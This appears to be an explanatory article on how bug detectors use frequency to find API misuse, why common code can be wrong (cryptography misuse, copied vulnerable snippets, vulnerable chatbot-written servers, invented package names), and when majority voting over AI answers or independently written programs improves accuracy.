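In 2019 the same group tried to remove as many causes of failure as they could. Their new detector, MUDetect, includes a call that merely fetches a value in a pattern only if the pattern uses that value. It drops a finding if the code matches another pattern it has learned, and it skips code in which a class uses its own functions. For the tests, the group enlarged MUBench to 191 misuses from real projects.

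*Investigating next steps in static API misuse detection* also compares 34 ways of ranking the findings. The best formula divides the number of times a pattern occurs by the number of times the same deviation occurs, then multiplies the result by a measure of how closely the flagged code otherwise fits the pattern. With this formula, 19 of the 34 known misuses that MUDetect detected were among the top 20 findings for their project. Ranking by pattern frequency alone put 14 there, and the average position of a real misuse fell from 92nd to 306th.

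On ten projects, 32 of MUDetect's 146 top findings were real misuses, a precision of 21.9%. None of the four older detectors exceeded 8.8% precision on the same projects. MUDetect's recall was 20.9%, about twice that of the next best detector.

False alarms caused by alternative patterns disappeared. Uncommon but legal uses now accounted for 84 of the 114 false alarms (74%), compared with 34% in the earlier study. Removing all the other false alarms would have raised MUDetect's precision to only about 28%.

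The largest gain in recall came from better examples. For each API, the researchers collected uses from up to 50 other projects and counted how many projects contained a pattern, instead of counting individual uses as before. A pattern that many unrelated teams follow is more likely to reflect something the library requires than one that a single team repeats hundreds of times in its own code. Precision rose to 33.0% and recall to 42.2%. The precision figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers supplied examples only for APIs they knew the project misused, which could have reduced the number of false reports.

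But with outside examples, MUDetect missed 17 misuses that it had found when it learned from the project itself. Ten of these involved a project's own API, which its developers may use differently than outsiders do.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Some new detectors still treat rarity as a sign of a mistake. *AFGNN* (Pirapuraj, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to sort uses of an API into clusters of similar code, and treats the small clusters as possible misuses. The paper reports a precision of 52.2% and a recall of 86.2% on 162 misuses and 162 correct uses from MUBench.

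Half the uses in that test set were wrong, so a program that flagged everything would have had 50% precision and 100% recall. Its F1, a score that combines the two, would have been 66.7%, slightly higher than AFGNN's 65.0%. The reported figures imply that AFGNN flagged nearly four in five of the correct uses. If it did the same in code where one use in 100 is wrong, its precision would be about 1%. With a stricter setting, AFGNN did better but still classified only 58.4% of the examples correctly. Pirapuraj and colleagues compare their result with MUDetect's 33.0%, but that figure comes from whole projects, where most uses are correct, so the comparison doesn't show that AFGNN is more precise.

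Other researchers have used past repairs, rather than frequency, as evidence that code is wrong. When a programmer fixes a bug, somebody has judged the old code to be wrong, however common it was. Nielebock, Blockhaus and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Change Rule Inference for Distance-Based API Misuse Detection*, turn a repair into a rule that flags other code if it resembles the faulty version more than the corrected one. In their best results, average precision was between 77.1% and 96.1%, counting only the API uses to which a rule applied. But a single rule finds very little, with average recall per rule ranging from 0.007% to 17.7%.

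Language models make it easier to apply such rules on a large scale. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) describes a system that starts from known bugs and searches for the same mistake elsewhere. The system reported 22,568 possible violations in Linux. Researchers checked 400 of them and found that 246 (61.5%) were real. *TyPatch* (2026) also uses a language model to derive rules from Linux repairs. It found 559 distinct bugs with these rules, and developers have confirmed 121 of them.

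Recall has varied widely. An earlier language-model detector found 48 of 291 misuses of deep learning libraries, or 16.5%. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (2025) reran the detector and measured a recall of 17.8%. *BugScope* (2025) tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on 33 known bugs and measured a recall of 42.4% and a precision of 65.4%.

CREED, a detector that returns to the 2001 idea of programmers' beliefs but doesn't count anything, scores higher. Liu and Böhme (2026) describe it in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. It asks a language model what a function's programmer assumed, whether the assumption is reasonable, and when it would fail. For example, one login function gave the same error message for an unknown user and for a wrong password, so that attackers couldn't find out which users existed. But it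 did an extra calculation only when the user existed, and the delay could reveal this. CREED found the flaw by examining the purpose of the code, without needing other login functions to compare it with.

CREED correctly explained 39 of 50 recent security flaws, a recall of 78%. Liu and Böhme read the first finding for each function and judged 37 of the 50 to be real, a precision of 74%. Most of the false alarms concerned dangers that other parts of the program already prevented. All 50 functions were known to contain a flaw, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary code, where flaws are rarer.

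Precision also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten AI models search 20 software projects for bugs and compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. No model found more than 20.8% of those bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one. But a panel of language models judged about 85% of a sample of the findings to be real bugs. A person who graded some of the same findings agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict.

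The low precision in PROBE therefore came mostly from an incomplete list of bugs. An incomplete list doesn't explain the poor results of the four Java detectors, because Amann and colleagues read and judged each finding themselves. It does limit their recall figures, since MUBench contains only misuses that somebody has found.

### When a list of mostly false alarms is worth reading

A ranked list can be useful even if most of its reports are wrong, provided that checking is quick and the bugs are serious. If a check takes time c and finding a real bug saves time L, reading a report is worthwhile on average when its chance of being real is greater than c/L. Amann and colleagues needed about five minutes per finding. If finding a real bug saves a team ten hours, the chance only has to exceed 5 minutes out of 600, or about 0.8%, which is far below the precision of three of the four detectors.

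At the overall precision of 7.4%, a reader would spend about 68 minutes to find each real misuse. At the 33.0% that MUDetect reached with examples from other projects, the time would fall to about 15 minutes. Some of the bugs justified that time. The group submitted eight sets of repairs for 16 previously unknown misuses, and developers had accepted three of the sets when the paper appeared. One accepted set stopped the Closure compiler from crashing on a faulty comment. Another fixed two places where a search could crash Apache Lucene, a widely used search library.

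Liu and Böhme measured how many findings a person must read for each known flaw. For CREED's full reports, the number was 7.9. Someone who read only the first two findings for each function would still catch 68% of the known flaws, while reading 2.9 findings for each one. Having other AI agents debate and filter CREED's findings lowered the number to 2.8, but the share of known flaws caught fell to 36%.

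This defense works only if the real mistakes are near the top of the list. DMMC ranked the two MUBench misuses it found 309th and 613th. A reader who spent five minutes on each report would need about 26 hours to reach the first. Checking all 22,568 reports from *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* at that speed would take about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Some real bugs also aren't worth the effort. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the AI models reported would still be unfixed after a decade.

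Low recall is a separate problem, and it remains even if reports are easy to check. A programmer could read all of DMMC's reports, fix every real misuse among them, and still leave 37 of the 39 original MUBench misuses in the code.

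## When is the common way of writing code the wrong one?

Every detector described so far assumes that programmers are right most of the time. That assumption is doubtful in cryptography. Most programmers don't write encryption algorithms themselves. They call a library, choose among its options, and supply keys and random numbers. Ordinary use doesn't reveal a bad choice, because the app runs just as smoothly with it.

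### Cryptography in Android apps

In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues checked apps from Google's store. Of the 11,748 that used cryptography, 10,327 (88%) contained at least one mistake.

In *Negative Results on Mining Crypto-API Usage Rules in Android Apps* (2019), Gao, Kong and colleagues set out to compile a list of rules for Java's standard cryptography library without asking experts to write every rule by hand. They decided against using a "majority contest", which treats the most frequent pattern as the correct one. The method had worked on operating systems, they argue, because most operating system developers have a lot of expertise. But most Android developers are novices, and earlier research had found that they generally use cryptography incorrectly.

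Their argument adds a condition to the assumption behind the 2001 detector. A majority is good evidence of a rule only if most people in it know the rule or copied someone who does.

Gao and colleagues took their data from AndroZoo, an archive of more than eight million Android app files. They chose apps with at least ten successive releases and dropped the releases that didn't use the library or that their tool couldn't analyze. This left 598,875 releases of 39,213 apps. The tool, CogniCrypt, compared each use of the library with rules that security experts had written, so its results didn't depend on how common a use was. It found at least one misuse in 96% of the releases, and the median release had four.

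Nearly half of the misuses came from the choice of algorithm for Java's "MessageDigest" class. The class computes a short fingerprint of a piece of data, which lets a program check later whether the data has changed. Many programmers chose MD5 or SHA-1, which are obsolete because attackers can produce two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint. Among the releases that used this class, 93% misused it at least once. Some of these cases are harmless. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) examined a sample of misuses by hand and found that one in four involving MessageDigest had nothing to do with security.

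A release counts toward the 96% even if it contains only one misuse. The rate per use is much lower. CogniCrypt reported 4.2 million misuses in 23.3 million uses, or about 18 for every 100, though a single use can contain several misuses. The two figures are compatible, since an app with ten uses would have an 86% chance of containing at least one mistake if each use had an independent 18% chance of being wrong. The worst class, which prepares a password for conversion into an encryption key, had 46 misuses per 100 uses.

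Most uses of the library were probably correct, so the 96% overstates the case against majority votes. A majority vote may still give the wrong answer for particular decisions, such as the choice of a fingerprint algorithm. Gao and colleagues counted about two million misuses in that choice, but they don't report how many times the apps made it in total, so we can't tell whether most of the choices were wrong.

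More recent studies show no clear improvement. *To Fix or Not to Fix* found insecure uses of cryptography in 88.1% of 936 open-source Java applications. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a review of earlier studies, reports that the share of Android apps with a cryptographic misuse ranged from 25% to 100%. Those studies were done in different years and examined between 45 and more than 500,000 apps, so the range can't show a trend.

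Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 507 apps that control robots, drones and wearable devices for *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications*. Their tool reported 12,975 misuses, and they confirmed 81% of the 244 they checked by hand. A fairly small group of apps produced a disproportionate number of the reports, so the average of about 26 per app doesn't describe a typical app.

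### The same score for opposite rules

The 2001 ranking formula can fail even when mistakes are in the minority, and if they become common enough, it supports the wrong rule. Suppose a codebase encrypts data in 1,000 places, and each has to supply a starting value. Generating a new random value every time is secure, but writing a fixed value into the program is not. Without this information, a detector can evaluate two possible rules, "the value must be random" and "the value must be fixed".

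With its usual benchmark of 90%, the formula gives these values of z.

| Secure uses | Insecure uses | z for "must be random" | z for "must be fixed" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 5.3 | −89.6 | Flags the 50 insecure uses |
| 820 | 180 | −8.4 | −75.9 | Finds no usable rule |
| 500 | 500 | −42.2 | −42.2 | Finds no usable rule |
| 50 | 950 | −89.6 | 5.3 | Flags the 50 secure uses |

The first and last rows have the same top score, 5.3, because in both cases 95% of programmers do the same thing and 5% do something else, and the formula uses no other information. A programmer who trusted the reports in the last case would replace secure code with insecure code in 50 places. A reader who knew some cryptography would see the problem at once, but could not find it from the counts alone.

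Collecting more code of the same kind makes the false rule look more certain. With 10,000 uses in the same proportions, its z would be 16.7.

In the second row, 18% of the uses are wrong, which is roughly the average rate that Gao and colleagues measured. The rule is correct and a large majority of programmers follow it, yet reports of its violations rank near the bottom of the list. A detector like PR-Miner, which requires 90% confidence, would discard the rule. Counting therefore works best on rules that nearly everyone already follows, and it may not help with rules that many people break.

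### Learning from updates

Gao and colleagues tried to learn from changes in code instead of counting patterns. They assumed that developers gradually notice their mistakes, so when an update changes how an app uses cryptography, the new version is usually the correct one. If that were true, a tool could learn the rules by comparing old and new versions.

They compared each release with the next and matched uses of the library in the same part of the code. In over 95% of the 3.3 million matched pairs, the same misuse was present before and after the update. Something had changed in the other 162,970 pairs.

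| Change from one release to the next | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A misuse became a correct use | 76,341 | 46.8% |
| A correct use became a misuse | 72,143 | 44.3% |
| One misuse replaced another | 14,486 | 8.9% |

Of the changes that either fixed or introduced a misuse, 51% fixed one and 49% introduced one. A tool without the rules built in could hardly use the direction of a change to identify the better version. About a quarter of the introduced misuses were ones that an earlier update had removed, which suggests that developers had often removed them by accident.

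Gao and colleagues conclude that most developers who try to fix a misuse don't know how. Their data also fit a kinder interpretation. Of the 90,827 changes that started from a misuse, 84% ended with a correct use, and the main problem was that other updates broke correct code almost as often. Both interpretations have the same consequence for someone trying to learn the rules.

Some code went back and forth between two wrong versions. Java's "Mac" class makes a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. A program must call "init" to supply the key, may call "update" to add data, and finishes with "doFinal". In 3,971 cases, a code change added a missing call to "init" but left the sequence incomplete. In 4,182 cases, a code change removed "init" from a sequence that already lacked a later step.

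The evidence from better developers was no clearer. Among apps rated at least 4.5 with a million or more installations, 55% of the changes introduced a misuse or replaced one with another. For financial apps that met the same standard, the figure was 63%, though it comes from only 619 changes.

### How a mistake becomes common

The simplest way for an error to become common is copying. Engler and colleagues found that programmers had pasted faulty code from one Linux driver into twenty places. The code used a piece of data before checking that it existed. Another error, a missing release of the main system lock, appeared in five device drivers. The twenty copies were still easy to detect because each contained two lines that contradicted each other. If detecting the mistake had required a comparison with other code, each copy would have made it look more normal.

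Copying also breaks the formula's assumption that each programmer decided independently. Suppose the 1,000 uses in the last row of the table above came from only 20 decisions, each appearing 50 times. Nineteen programmers chose a fixed value and one chose a random value. Applied to those 20 decisions, the formula gives the false rule a z of about 0.7 instead of 5.3, because the other 980 uses are copies and add no evidence.

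Counting projects instead of individual uses, as MUDetect did, removes the effect of copies within one project, but not of copies that many projects took from the same outside source. Projects often copied cryptography code this way. *CRYLOGGER* (Piccolboni, Di Guglielmo and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that more than 15% of the apps in Google's store contained code taken from Stack Overflow, the programming Q&A site, and that about 98% of those apps had at least one misuse. *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses* cites a count of 196,403 apps with copied misuses.

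App developers may never see the faulty code, because it can come from libraries written by other companies. Piccolboni and colleagues cite studies in which such libraries accounted for up to 90% of the misuses in Android apps. Li and colleagues found that old toolkits for connected devices had spread obsolete algorithms across different brands of robot. A count of apps or robots would treat each copy of the shared code as a separate vote for it.

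Sometimes an insecure default makes a mistake common. Olaiya and Nadkarni (2025), in *From base cases to backdoors*, collected 140,431 cryptographic calls and method definitions from 20,508 apps for connected devices. Many of the calls look ordinary. For example, a program can ask Java for "AES", a strong encryption method, in the usual way without saying how to apply it to a long message. Java then defaults to a mode called ECB, which encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks produce identical output and an observer can see where data repeats.

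Olaiya and Nadkarni also found misuses that did look strange. Some apps hid the name of a weak algorithm in a separate part of the program, where checking tools wouldn't detect it. A detector that looks for odd code might catch those misuses but would miss the ordinary call for "AES".

Programmers can also keep following a convention after the reason for it is gone. In one commercial system that Engler and colleagues checked, the code tested in four places whether a function called "GetFrame" had failed. The function couldn't fail, because it never returned to the code that called it. An early version could fail, and programmers had rightly tested for it. Later somebody changed the function but left the old tests, and new programmers took those tests as the correct way to call it. They also assumed that the lines after the call would run, but those lines never did.

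In other cases, nobody knows the rule yet. Chen, Liao and colleagues point out in *Patch-Guided Vulnerability Detection* that insecure uses often outnumber secure ones before anyone has discovered a vulnerability. Their main example is GeoTools, a library for geographic data that used another library, JXPath, to look up information with short text queries. JXPath also let a query call functions, so an attacker who could write the query could run commands through it. The fix gave JXPath an empty list of permitted functions.

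Neither JXPath's documentation nor the GeoTools code had included any security guidance about these calls. If one programmer had supplied an empty list before the discovery, the secure call would have been the exception. A frequency detector might have reported it as a mistake, and a colleague might reasonably have deleted it as unnecessary.

### Assumptions that everybody shares

Programmers can also make the same mistake independently because they share a false belief. A famous example comes from binary search, the standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, decides which half must contain the target, and repeats this on that half. Textbooks long gave the middle position as (low + high) / 2, where "low" and "high" are the ends of the part still to be searched.

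The formula (low + high) / 2 correctly gives the midpoint between two positions in a list, but an ordinary whole number in Java can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, their sum of 3.5 billion is too large, and the computer stores it as −794,967,296. Half of that is a negative position, which doesn't exist, so the program crashes. Writing low + (high − low) / 2 instead gives the correct answer, 1.75 billion. Java's own standard library contained the faulty version for about nine years, until 2006. The mistake survived because few people had lists with more than a billion items, and on shorter lists the two formulas give the same answer.

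PostgreSQL, MySQL and other databases made the same false assumption about saving data. An operating system keeps newly written data in memory for a while, and a program that needs the data on disk calls "fsync". If this call failed, PostgreSQL used to try again and treat a later success as proof that all the data was on disk. On Linux, that could be false, because the system could mark the unsaved data as saved after a failure, and the second call would then succeed without writing it. PostgreSQL's developers learned of this in 2018, after relying on the retry for about twenty years, and changed the program to stop and recover from its log instead.

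Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced a more recent case in *Eradicating the Unseen*. A short piece of JavaScript runs a simple web server that sends out the files in one folder. When a visitor asks for a file, the program adds the requested name to the folder's path. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a request with enough of them can leave the folder and reach other files on the computer, such as the list of user accounts.

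The oldest copy found dates from 2010, on a GitHub page for sharing short pieces of code. A commenter warned in 2012 that it was unsafe. In 2014 another developer raised the same concern, and someone else tested the code and declared it safe. Another warning followed in 2018, and a developer replied that the commenter hadn't understood the issue. Meanwhile, the code spread to several programming courses and to Stack Overflow, where one page containing it has had more than 758,000 views.

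The people who called the code safe had probably tested it with the wrong tool. Web browsers and curl, a common program for making web requests, remove the two dots from an address before sending it, so the attack never reached the server. An attacker can easily use a program that leaves the dots in. More tests of the same kind would have increased the agreement without adding any evidence, because the tools would have removed the dots every time.

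Akhoundali and colleagues settled the question by attacking the code. They searched GitHub for similar programs, ran each one in isolation, and tried to read a file that the server should have kept private, which worked on 1,756 projects. Each success proves that the flaw is real, regardless of what most developers believe about the code. Only 14% of the projects they notified have fixed the flaw.

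### Common mistakes in AI-written code

Language models learn to program from public code and discussions about it, so they can learn common mistakes too. Akhoundali and colleagues asked eight chatbot versions, ten times each, to write a file server without outside libraries, then attacked the resulting programs.

| Request | Vulnerable programs, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 (95%) |
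| Now make that server secure | 42 (52.5%) |
| Write a secure file server | 56 (70%) |

Only four of the 80 programs from the first request were safe. Even if all four came from the same chatbot, its other six programs were vulnerable, so a majority vote over ten runs would have favored the flaw for each of the eight chatbots. GPT-3.5 and one version of Microsoft's Copilot never wrote a safe server under any of the three requests, so someone who took ten matching answers as a sign of quality would have trusted those two most.

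These chatbots are now several generations old, and current models may do much better on this task. The experiment still shows how repeated sampling can reproduce a mistake instead of exposing it. The models did have some relevant knowledge, since a follow-up request for security removed the flaw from nearly half of the programs. Akhoundali and colleagues add that forum readers can at least see the objections to a piece of code, while a chatbot user sees only the chatbot's answer.

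Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and researchers have newer measurements of this problem. A package is a library that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. An attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with harmful code, which runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's advice.

According to *PackMonitor* (2026), an earlier study of 16 models found that 19.7% of the packages they recommended didn't exist. Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Across 199,840 answers, each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of its package references. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured a much higher average, 24.7%,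 for Python across eight other models.

Random choice explains only part of the problem. When the software always took the most probable next piece of text, the eight models' average rate of invented names for Python was still 19.3%. An invented name can therefore be a model's most likely answer, and asking again may well produce the same name.

Churilov asked each model each question only once, so the results show how often different models invent the same name, but not how often one model repeats itself. Together, the five models invented 2,282 distinct names. All five invented 104 of these (4.6%), though not necessarily in answer to the same question. More than half of the shared names differed from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that models may learn such names from tutorials that refer to a package informally, or produce them by extending a naming convention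 to cases where it doesn't apply.

Very high frequency can still be a useful sign that a name is real. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined chatbot-written code and found that module names appearing in hundreds of samples were never invented. This doesn't conflict with Churilov's result, because the 104 shared names appeared 2,699 times in total, an average of about 26 times each. Real packages are useful for many different tasks, so a popular one can appear far more often.

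For package names, though, nobody needs to rely on frequency, because a program can look them up in the registry. The lookup can still give wrong results. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used old lists of packages and counted some correct code as wrong, because Python programs sometimes use a different name for a package than the registry does. Correcting these problems lowered each model's rate by about a fifth. A package that is in the registry also isn't necessarily safe to install. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the invented names, and at least one of the new packages contained malicious code.

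## What does a majority vote among AI answers measure?

A majority vote over repeated answers would have kept the flaw in the unsafe file servers that chatbots wrote. But majority voting has raised language models' scores on mathematics tests by more than ten percentage points, and it helped a small model complete more than a million steps without an error. Whether a vote helps depends on how the model's answers to the question are distributed.

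### Self-consistency step by step

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, researchers had recently found that models solve arithmetic problems better if they write out their reasoning before the answer. The usual practice was to have the software take the most probable word at each point, which produces one line of reasoning and one answer. Self-consistency replaces this with four steps:

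1. Give the model the question, along with a few worked examples that show written reasoning.
2. Switch on the random choice of words and collect many samples. Wang and colleagues used 40.
3. Extract the final answer from each sample. For arithmetic, their software took the first number after the words "The answer is" and ignored the reasoning.
4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.

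Suppose a woman has 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. One sample subtracts 3 and then 4. Another adds 3 and 4 and subtracts 7. Both get $18. A sample that leaves out the 4 eggs she baked with gets $26, one that leaves out the 3 she ate gets $24, and one that incorrectly calculates the remainder as 8 eggs gets $16. The vote returns $18, although three of the five samples are wrong.

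The rationale for majority voting is Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that there are several correct ways to reach the one right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. The procedure doesn't check whether this is true of a given question. It also needs answers that software can match, so that "$18" and "18 dollars" count as the same vote. For an essay or a plan, somebody would first have to define when two answers agree.

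| Model and task | One answer | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, grade-school word problems | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| A version of GPT-3, the same problems | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| UL2, the same problems | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| UL2, whether a coin is still heads up after four possible flips | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| UL2, joining the last letters of four words | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These models are long out of date, but their results still help show when voting works. Voting added about 18 percentage points for the two models that already solved more than half the word problems. On the coin task, UL2 did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and a majority vote over 40 answers was no more accurate than a single answer.

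### Condorcet's jury theorem

A 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Condorcet predicts the coin result. It concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

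If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, only slightly more often than one voter. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that larger groups gain much more. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

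| Number of voters | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 51% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 51.5% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 52.7% | 24.7% |
| 51 | 92.6% | 55.7% | 7.4% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 58.0% | 2.1% |

If voters are more often wrong than right, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate, and its accuracy falls as steeply as it would rise if they were right that often instead. Accuracy improves slowly when voters are only slightly better than chance: a majority vote among 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time is right only about 74% of the time.

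### More than two possible answers

Most questions that people put to language models have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin proved that a version of the theorem still holds for such questions. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any one wrong answer, the chance that the correct answer gets the most votes, though not necessarily half of them, approaches 100% as the group grows.

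Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 30% of its samples and each of ten wrong answers in 7%. In 100 samples, the correct answer will get about 30 votes and each wrong one about 7. The vote will almost always be right, even though the model is wrong 70% of the time.

Suppose another model is also right in 30% of its samples but gives one particular wrong answer in 40%, with the rest scattered among other answers. In a vote over 100 samples, the correct answer beats that wrong one only about one time in ten. Over 1,000 samples, it almost never does. Taking a single sample would be better, since it has a 30% chance of being right.

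The two models have the same accuracy, so we can't tell from accuracy on single answers whether voting will help. That depends on whether the errors are spread across different answers or concentrated on one.

A vote over repeated samples measures which answer the model gives most often, and extra samples only make that measurement more precise. List and Goodin calculated what happens when three options attract 40%, 35% and 25% of voters on average. The 40% option wins outright in 41% of votes among 11 people, 69% among 101 and 96.5% among 1,001. The calculation doesn't depend on which option is correct, so the 40% option becomes more likely to win as the group grows even if it is wrong.

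*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) studies the limit of this process, in which the number of samples is infinite and the result no longer depends on chance. To approximate that limit with less computation, the method samples until the leading answer is very probably the model's most frequent one. Sampling stops early if the first few answers agree and continues if they differ. On one set of mathematics problems, an average of three samples gave the same accuracy as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. An early stop saves computing time, but it is no evidence that the answer is right, because sampling also stops early when a model nearly always makes the same mistake.

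*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gain from majority voting can depend on how difficult the questions are. Compared with single answers from small open models, self-consistency raised accuracy from 74.2% to 80.8% on grade-school problems, but only from 11.7% to 12.5% on competition problems. Yang and colleagues also collected cases in which most answers were wrong but at least one was right, so a majority vote scores 0% on them by construction. A later section covers voting rules designed to recover the right answer in such cases.

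### When voters make the same mistakes

The jury theorem also assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voters who don't influence one another may still not be independent in this sense. Jurors who vote in secret and have never spoken to each other have still heard the same witnesses, so if a witness lies convincingly, many of them will be wrong together. Different language models can likewise share training text, and in a vote they all read the same wording of the question.

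Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one voter's being right gives no information about whether another is, and 1 if all voters are always right or wrong together. If N voters are each right with probability p, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the share of correct votes is:

Variance = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Variance measures how much the share fluctuates by chance. Each vote has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of votes adds an amount proportional to r because the two tend to move together. With r = 0, the formula shrinks to p(1 − p)/N, the value for independent voters. Comparing the two gives the effective number of voters, meaning how many independent voters would produce the same variance:

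Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 25 votes with r = 0.5, the effective number of votes is 25/13, or about 1.9. As N grows, it approaches 1/r and can't exceed that limit.

| Correlation | 25 votes count as | 1,000 votes count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 20.2 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number is a useful warning against counting 25 matching answers as 25 pieces of evidence, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Two imaginary models that answer yes-or-no questions illustrate this.

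| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sample is right | 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 75% on four-fifths of the questions, 0% on the rest |
| Average accuracy of one sample | 60% | 60% |
| Correlation between samples | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Effective number for 25 samples | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of a vote over very many samples | 50% | 80% |

Voting makes Model A worse and Model B much better, although both have the same average accuracy p and correlation r. With very many samples, the majority is right on every question where a single sample is more likely right than wrong, and wrong on every question where it is more likely wrong. Model A is more likely right than wrong on half the questions, and Model B on 80% of them. These shares can't be worked out from p and r.

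In this example, the samples are independent once the question is fixed, because each is a separate random draw. They are correlated only across questions, because some questions are harder than others. The encyclopedia describes the same problem for human voters. Their votes become independent if we hold fixed everything that could affect several of them at once, but some of those circumstances will be misleading, and in those cases the voters will usually be wrong. For repeated samples from one model, the jury theorem therefore applies to each question separately. On questions where each sample is more likely to be wrong than right, adding samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

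Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a smoother version of this idea for votes among different models on true-or-false questions. They assume that each question has a hidden difficulty that affects all the models, and that each model adds some random variation of its own. If every model has accuracy α and the hidden scores of any two have correlation ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large group is:

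Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With models that are 80% accurate and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives an error rate of about 12%. This is better than the 20% error rate of a single model, but adding more models can't reduce it further. The figure assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve and that all pairs of models are equally correlated, so it illustrates a limit and doesn't predict the result for a particular group.

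Both formulas also treat a vote as either right or wrong. When there are many possible answers, the outcome depends heavily on whether the wrong voters choose the same wrong answer. The next section describes research that measured this directly for language models.

### Programs written by separate teams

Decades before language models, engineers disputed whether votes were independent in N-version programming, a method dating from 1978 in which separately written programs vote on the answer. The method was appealing because if three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

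Manufacturers were already using related designs in safety systems. The Airbus A310 had two different programs for its flap controls, which disconnected if the outputs differed too much. Swedish railways switched signals to red when two programs disagreed. These designs treated disagreement as a sign of error, so a mistake was dangerous only if both programs made it.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of that danger. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same written requirements, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile to intercept an incoming object. To do this, it evaluated 15 conditions, most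 of them geometric, and produced 241 separate results.

Each student tested their program, which then had to pass 200 random test cases. Every program got a different set of cases, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results for an input differed.

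Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Using the same kind of statistic as the 2001 bug detector, Knight and Leveson calculated a z of about 100 and rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

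Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. Other programs, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero but not for an angle of 180 degrees, which also makes a line.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. In the first analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so shared teachers couldn't explain them. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the replies were surprisingly similar. The programming problem itself was a common cause of faults, and keeping the programmers apart could not remove it.

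Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment, arguing that the students who wrote its programs had worked too casually and that 200 tests were too few. They predicted that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs were accepted.

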